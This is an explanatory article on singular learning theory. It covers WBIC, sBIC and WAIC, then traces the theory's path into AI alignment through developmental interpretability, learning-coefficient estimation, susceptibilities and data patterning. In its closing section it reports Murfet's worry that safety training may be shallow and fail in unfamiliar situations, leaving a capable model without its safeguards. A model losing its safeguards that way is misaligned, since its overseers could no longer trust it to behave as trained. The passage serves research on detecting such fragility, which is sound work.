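In *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, Imai (2019) identified one part of the error. On average, WBIC is less than the sum of the two leading terms of the free energy by an amount called the singular fluctuation. The estimate of this amount is β/2 times the sum, over all observations, of the posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ | w). The simulation that produced WBIC also provides these variances, so the correction takes almost no extra computation. Imai tested it on two regressions that predict the strength of pine timber, and on the mixture of two normals with data from a single standard normal. The table gives the results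 as free energies, with the signs reversed from Imai's.

| Model | Reference value | WBIC | Corrected WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine regression on density, n = 42 | 310.13 | 308.09 | 310.10 |
| Pine regression on resin-adjusted density, n = 42 | 301.70 | 299.33 | 300.83 |
| Normal mixture, n = 50 | 74.32 | 73.36 | 73.90 |
| Normal mixture, n = 200 | 288.84 | 287.81 | 288.40 |

The correction brings every value closer to the reference, which is exact for the regressions and a Monte Carlo estimate for the mixture. But choosing between the two regressions depends on the difference between their values, and the correction makes that difference slightly less accurate. The exact difference is 8.42, while WBIC gives 8.77 and the corrected version gives 9.27. The correction also doesn't solve the problem of wide priors. In Friel and colleagues' example, it is about 1/2 whatever the prior, so it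 would leave an error of about 3 with a prior variance of 1,000.

The theory requires only that β shrink like a constant divided by log n, and *Learning under Singularity* (2024) points out that different constants can give conflicting results. It also calls WBIC redundant where mathematicians already know the learning coefficient.

### sBIC

Drton and Plummer designed sBIC to use those known coefficients. In the example with ranks 0 and 1, with the likelihood of rank 0 set to 1, the marginal likelihood of rank 1 is roughly 1,000 if the true rank is 0 and 0.1 if the true rank is 1. sBIC averages these two values, weighting each by the posterior probability of the rank it assumes.

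Those probabilities depend on the marginal likelihoods, which are what the researcher wants to estimate. So Drton and Plummer put the unknown answer into the weights and solve for it. Call it x. Rank 0 has no parameters to average over, so its marginal likelihood is 1 and the weights are proportional to 1 and x:

x = (1,000 · 1 + 0.1 · x)/(1 + x).

Multiplying out gives x² + 0.9x − 1,000 = 0, whose only positive solution is about 31.2. The sBIC of rank 1 is the logarithm of x, 3.44. Drton and Plummer leave out the minus sign of the free energy, so higher is better on their scale. The BIC of rank 1 is log 0.1, or −2.30, and rank 0 scores 0 on both criteria. So sBIC favors rank 1 by 31 to 1, while BIC favors rank 0 by 10 to 1. True rank 0 gets a weight of 3% in the average, but it accounts for nearly all of x because its approximation is 10,000 times the one for true rank 1.

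With more models the calculation starts from the smallest and works upward. Each model has its own quadratic,

x² + bx − c = 0,

where b and c depend only on the maximized likelihoods, the learning coefficients and the solutions for smaller models. As c is positive, there is always exactly one positive solution.

Drton and Plummer say that they motivated this system of equations heuristically and did not deduce it. They proved that, under their assumptions, the probability that sBIC picks the smallest true model approaches 1 as the sample grows, and that sBIC stays within a bounded distance of the log marginal likelihood for any true model. In a regular model, sBIC is the same as BIC.

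They then compared the criteria on reduced-rank regression with ten outcomes, fifteen inputs and a true rank of 5, with each of the five signal components weaker than the last. In 200 simulations with n = 300, sBIC chose rank 5 in the vast majority of cases, while BIC chose 3 or 4 in nearly all of them. At n = 1,000, each criterion chose the wrong rank only twice, with BIC choosing 4 and sBIC choosing 6. This test is harder than Watanabe's, and it shows that BIC's excess penalty can make it choose too low a rank at moderate sample sizes.

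WBIC's choices varied more than those of sBIC in this simulation. Drton and Plummer caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because they used the default priors in Watanabe's code and tuning them would have improved WBIC. Their simulations also ran for only 11,000 steps, compared with 250,000 in Watanabe's experiment. They conclude only that sBIC can match the state of the art in choosing a rank.

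### Bounds and priors

The main practical limit on sBIC is that it needs learning coefficients. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory*, Plummer (2012) counted only two model classes for which mathematicians had completely worked out these coefficients: reduced-rank regression and one-dimensional normal mixtures. Upper bounds can replace the exact values and are often easy to get. The bound is half the difference between the dimension of the model and the dimension of the set of parameter values that give the true distribution.

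Drton and Plummer tried such bounds on the galaxies data, a familiar test case for mixture models. BIC favoured three to five components. Their version of sBIC peaked at six and gave probabilities closer to those from a full Bayesian analysis.

The bounds depend on the prior, and a poor choice can make the criterion select the wrong model. Latent class analysis divides people into hidden groups according to their answers to yes-or-no questions. With a uniform prior on the group sizes, sBIC nearly always chose six groups, the maximum allowed, when the true number was three or four. A uniform prior puts considerable probability on group sizes near zero, and a model with empty groups behaves like a smaller model with a small penalty. Priors that discourage empty groups worked much better. With eight questions, four equal groups and n = 100, BIC found the right number of groups in 53 of 100 data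 sets, and sBIC with such a prior found it in 96.

Watanabe had made a related point about WBIC, that small penalties help prediction but make it easier to choose too large a model. He recommends Jeffreys' prior for researchers who mainly want to identify a true model of finite size. This prior is zero at the singular points and raises λ to at least half the parameter count.

A model's sBIC score also depends on which smaller models the researcher includes, and all of them must be fitted. This is little trouble with six ranks, but it rules out the usual shortcuts when there are too many models to try them all.

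### The announced questions

The workshop's list of main open problems centred on WAIC, Watanabe's estimate of prediction error, and included neither criterion. WAIC is the average of −log p*(Xᵢ) over the data plus V/n. Here p* is the model's prediction after averaging over the posterior, and V is the sum of the posterior variances of log p(Xᵢ | w), this time at β = 1. AIC, on the same scale, is the average loss at the best fit plus d/n, where d is the parameter count. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, V approaches d, and WAIC and AIC agree up to an error smaller than 1/n.

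The organizers had asked how WAIC relates to other criteria, and Plummer compared it with DIC in the June 2012 talk. DIC's derivation assumes that the posterior is approximately normal and that some distribution in the model is close to the truth. Singular models violate the first assumption, so Plummer concluded that DIC cannot be applied to them. WAIC requires neither assumption, but its penalty resembles Gelman's estimate of the effective number of parameters, which DIC users already knew. Gelman's estimate is twice the posterior variance of the whole log-likelihood, while WAIC's penalty is the sum of the posterior variances of each observation's log-likelihood.

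In 2010, before the workshop, Watanabe had published a paper on the asymptotic equivalence of WAIC and Bayesian cross-validation, which scores a model on observations left out of the fit. WAIC estimates the loss on a new observation, whereas BIC approximates the free energy. Watanabe left the theoretical comparison of WAIC and WBIC in singular models to future study.

The finite-sample question is harder to settle from this work. In Watanabe's theory, the average of WAIC differs from the average prediction loss by order 1/n², far less than the penalty V/n. But this result concerns averages as n grows, so it doesn't show how much WAIC varies from one small data set to another. The experiments by Friel and colleagues and by Imai cover small samples, but they measure WBIC. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) also gives finite-sample results, on how the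 Laplace approximation to the marginal likelihood fails in linear models.

The papers on WBIC and sBIC do not treat missing data or measurement error as separate problems. Their closest example is factor analysis, which treats each measured variable as a combination of hidden factors and noise. Drton and Plummer applied sBIC to a factor analysis of six exchange rates, where BIC overstated the certainty that there were two factors and sBIC came closer to the full Bayesian answer. Both criteria need a likelihood, so neither extends to generalized estimating equations.

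## How the theory reached developmental interpretability

Singular learning theory came to AI alignment mainly through Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), which predates the workshop. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, recounts this in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a May 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP. Murfet began to take deep learning seriously as a scientific subject after the Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on how networks improve with scale. Murfet opened Watanabe's book, thought it couldn't be true that geometry was useful for statistics, put the book away, and came back to it later. By about 2020, Murfet and the statistician Susan Wei, a colleague, were studying how the theory applied to neural networks.

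Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote to Murfet to ask what singular learning theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet missed the first email and initially replied that the theory was no use. Reading more about the alignment problem changed Murfet's mind, and by the middle of 2023 Murfet had outlined a research programme. The theory predicts that Bayesian learning jumps between qualitatively different solutions as data accumulate. By analogy with developmental biology, researchers might learn how a network's internal structure forms by watching for such changes during training. Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students developed these ideas into developmental interpretability.

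Hoogland and Liam Carroll introduced the theory to alignment researchers in posts on the forum LessWrong. Skalse (2023) later replied to some of their claims in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. The first large meeting came after the posts, in June 2023. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) announced two weeks of events from 19 June to 1 July, with live-streamed tutorials from the Topos Institute in the first week and research talks in the second. Hoogland and van Wingerden went on to lead Timaeus, a research organization for singular learning theory and developmental interpretability that at first worked remotely, largely through online seminars. Timaeus started in about October 2023, judging by a post of 28 February 2024 titled "Timaeus's First Four Months".

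Lin, who lectured at the workshop and announced the summit twelve years later, is the clearest personal link to 2011. Murfet also names Lin as an exception in a field that then consisted mostly of Watanabe, Watanabe's students and a few collaborators in Japan. In the announcement, Lin credits Watanabe's work but does not mention the workshop. Andrew Critch's website still hosts the *AIM 2011 Singular Learning Theory slides*, but that is not evidence that Murfet or Timaeus learned the theory from them.

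### The local learning coefficient

Watanabe's learning coefficient describes a whole model, but a trained network is a single point in the model's parameter space. Edmund Lau, a doctoral student of Murfet's, and co-authors therefore defined a version for the neighbourhood of one point. Their paper came out in August 2023 as *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* and was later retitled *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

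Let w* be a local minimum of the loss L, the average of −log p(X | w) over the true distribution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter values whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the region shrinks much more slowly, and λ = 1/4. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance ε takes λ more bits of precision in the weights.

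Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and co-authors estimate λ from samples instead:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

Here Lₙ is the loss on n training examples. The first part of the formula is a local version of WBIC, and the rest isolates λ. Since the WBIC paper arose from the workshop, this formula is the closest technical link between the workshop and alignment research.

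The case of a single weight w illustrates what the formula measures. If the loss rises as cw², the samples have a density proportional to e^(−nβcw²), and the average of nβcw² is 1/2 whatever the value of c. If the loss rises as w⁴, the corresponding average is 1/4, and if the weight has no effect on the loss, it is 0.

To keep the samples near the trained weights w*, Lau and co-authors multiply the sampling density by e^(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2). A larger γ holds the samples closer to w*. They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, moves the weights slightly to reduce the loss and slightly back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. A step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

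Murfet had been very pessimistic about estimating the coefficient in large networks, because nobody can sample their posteriors accurately. Lau and co-authors tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. Miki Aoyagi, another lecturer at the workshop, had recently derived the exact coefficients for these networks. The estimates were accurate in networks of up to 100 million parameters, both at a true minimum and at the minimum reached in training.

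Deep linear networks are less degenerate than real ones, though, and Murfet warned that researchers had "basically no idea" whether the estimates are right for language models. He trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute size. Comparisons between similar networks can still be informative. When Lau and co-authors trained the image classifier ResNet18 with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated LLC fell and test accuracy rose, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

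### Stages in training

Singular learning theory gives reason to expect learning in stages because the two leading terms of the free energy, nLₙ(w*) and λ log n, trade off against each other. A simple solution with a higher loss can have the lower free energy while n is small, but the first term grows faster than the second, so a more accurate, more complex solution eventually has less.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated the loss and local learning coefficient (LLC) of different solutions in a small network that represents six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five features as a pentagon and leaves out the sixth, with a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7. Arranging all six as a hexagon lowers the loss to 0.048 but constrains three more parameters, each of which adds 1/2 to the LLC, bringing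 it to 8.5. In these networks, both Bayesian inference and ordinary training moved abruptly between such arrangements, and the estimated LLC jumped when they did.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in the training of two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and marked a boundary between stages wherever it levelled off. They then compared the stages with separate measurements of each network's behaviour and internal structure.

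They found five stages in the language model. It learned which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow which in the first stage, and common longer sequences in the second. During the third and fourth it built an induction circuit, which lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The parts that look back at the previous token formed in the third stage, and the parts that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it formed in the fourth. The regression model first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialized to the kind of problems it was trained on.

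Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the training from different random starting points. In the regression model, standard measures of curvature did not show clear boundaries where the LLC did. However, only most of the stages matched visible changes, and both networks were tiny. Murfet reported similar stages in preliminary work on GPT-2 Small, which has 160 million parameters, but said it was unclear whether the same is true of very large models. These learn many things at once, so one part may change abruptly while the overall loss falls smoothly. Murfet's group therefore also estimates the LLC of single components by freezing all the other weights.

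### From one number to responses to data

Since 2025 Timaeus's researchers have focused on how the data shape a network's structure. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced susceptibilities, a notion from statistical physics. They choose a quantity to observe, for example one that depends on a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text). The susceptibility is how fast the quantity's posterior average changes when the data distribution shifts slightly, say towards more computer code. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, the pattern of responses separated groups of heads whose functions were already known.

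*Bayesian influence functions* apply a similar calculation to individual training examples. Classical influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one example counted for more, but they require the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist in a singular model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the single trained model with samples from a posterior. The influence of an example on a quantity is the negative covariance, across these samples, between that quantity and the loss on the example. If the quantity tends to be low when the loss on the example is high, giving the example more weight raises the quantity.

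In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped patterns in text by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They found 510 interpretable clusters, 50.8% of which matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a widely used method that splits a network's activity into interpretable parts. The clusters stayed coherent when measured with susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The overlap suggests that susceptibilities detect real structure, but the unmatched clusters could be new information or noise.

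A stronger test is to use the measurements to change what a network learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used a small language model's susceptibilities to calculate how to reweight its training data, and could speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit. In a second task, on balancing parentheses, they steered training towards one of two algorithms by targeting the algorithms' LLCs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the method to try to remove biases from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

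### Gradient descent and finite data

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian posteriors, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows a single path through the parameter space. Murfet concedes that the step from Bayesian posteriors to SGD has no rigorous justification, and *Patterning* states in a footnote that it assumes SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours. Murfet defends the step partly on the evidence that SGD and the posterior agreed in the toy model, and also argues that the LLC is meaningful without the Bayesian interpretation, as a measure of how the loss responds when the weights change.

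Skalse does not press this objection and holds that SGD behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice. A commenter on Skalse's post disagreed, pointing to networks trained on modular addition that sometimes memorize the answers instead of finding the general rule. Skalse answered that the memorizing solution also has some posterior probability, so it should sometimes turn up. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) narrows the gap between SGD and Bayesian sampling mathematically by showing that gradient descent with added noise, at a small learning rate, drifts from less singular regions to more singular ones. The result doesn't cover non-analytic activation functions such as ReLU.

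The theorems also describe the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that the approximation error could be enormous at any real sample size, perhaps exponential in something like the number of parameters. Murfet agrees that the smaller terms can matter, and in the toy model the constant term was not negligible at the sample sizes used. The theory alone therefore cannot establish that a real network will go through stages. Evidence for that has to come from experiments like Hoogland and colleagues', which depend on the sampler.

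### What the sampler measures

Baker and colleagues say their method is limited mainly by the quality of the sampling. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different way to measure volume, partly because SGLD needs many passes through the data to converge.

Researchers outside Timaeus ran the most detailed test so far. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how the model Pythia-1B learns to close nested brackets. They switched off parts of the network to identify 26 components responsible for this ability, then measured the geometry around all 144 components at 154 points in training.

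With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A spring stiff enough to prevent this produced samples that reflected only the spring. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same. In that region, the first correction to ordinary curvature typically changed the estimate by only 0.03%. The network can still be highly singular, because curvature already accounts for directions in which the weights have no effect. But more exotic singularities hardly contributed at this scale.

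The geometry was somewhat related to function. In the finished model, ranking the components by their LLC estimates gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of switching them off, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Over training, changes in a component's total curvature had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But pairing each component's curvature with the median importance of all components gave 0.50, so most of the agreement is a trend shared by the whole model.

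Samples from outside the safe region still tracked the growth of one piece of information inside the network, the distance to the last unmatched bracket, which no local measure did. They may therefore track learning, but it is doubtful that they measure the LLC as the theory defines it. Hoogland and colleagues reported stable estimates with a sufficiently stiff spring, but stable estimates could still measure something other than the LLC.

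### Skalse's criticism

Skalse mainly disputed the claim that the theory explains why neural networks generalize, meaning why they predict well on new data even though they have enough parameters to fit the training data in countless ways that would predict badly. Hoogland's post had linked singularities to fewer effective parameters, simpler functions and better generalization. Skalse objected that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. Whether it does depends on how the model's parameters map to functions, and the general theory includes little about that map.

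Skalse's example is a model of fourth-degree polynomials with 15 parameters. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two others, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. By the monomial rule, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 whichever polynomial is true, so λ is always 5/2. The multiplicity slightly favours the constant, so the example does not support Skalse's argument that the theory favours a complicated polynomial. A smaller model, f(x) = a³ + bx⁴, does support it. The constant function 1 has λ = 1, while x⁴ has λ = 2/3, because near a = 0 the loss rises only like a⁶.

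Murfet, who was unsure which polynomial had the lower coefficient, accepted that such models exist but separated two questions. He said the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalize, but not why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, because almost none of its results are specific to neural networks. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also acknowledged that people at the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere had come away believing that the theory had answered the second, harder question. Both expected the theory to be more useful for understanding abrupt changes during training, which developmental interpretability studies.

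### The case for alignment

Murfet's argument for the theory's relevance starts from current safety training, which works largely by adjusting the data a model learns from. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, makes the same point about most modern alignment techniques. Murfet worries that general abilities such as planning reflect deep patterns that recur throughout the data, whereas the behaviour instilled by safety training may be shallower. In unfamiliar situations, the shallower structure may break first, leaving a capable model without its safeguards. A theory of how data shape a model's internal structure might show which parts are fragile before they break. In 2024 Murfet called this a motivating story without much support yet.

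The later experiments support the first part of the argument, that changing the data can change internal structure predictably. They do not show that anyone can distinguish robust from fragile safety training in a frontier model. The work on reward models is the closest to current practice.

Funders have nonetheless become much more interested. In June 2026, Timaeus's leaders and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute launched a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). They soon renamed it Resolution, partly after resolution of singularities, as Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Singular learning theory is only one of the approaches the grant will fund. In its launch statement, Resolution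 wrote that the theory might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.
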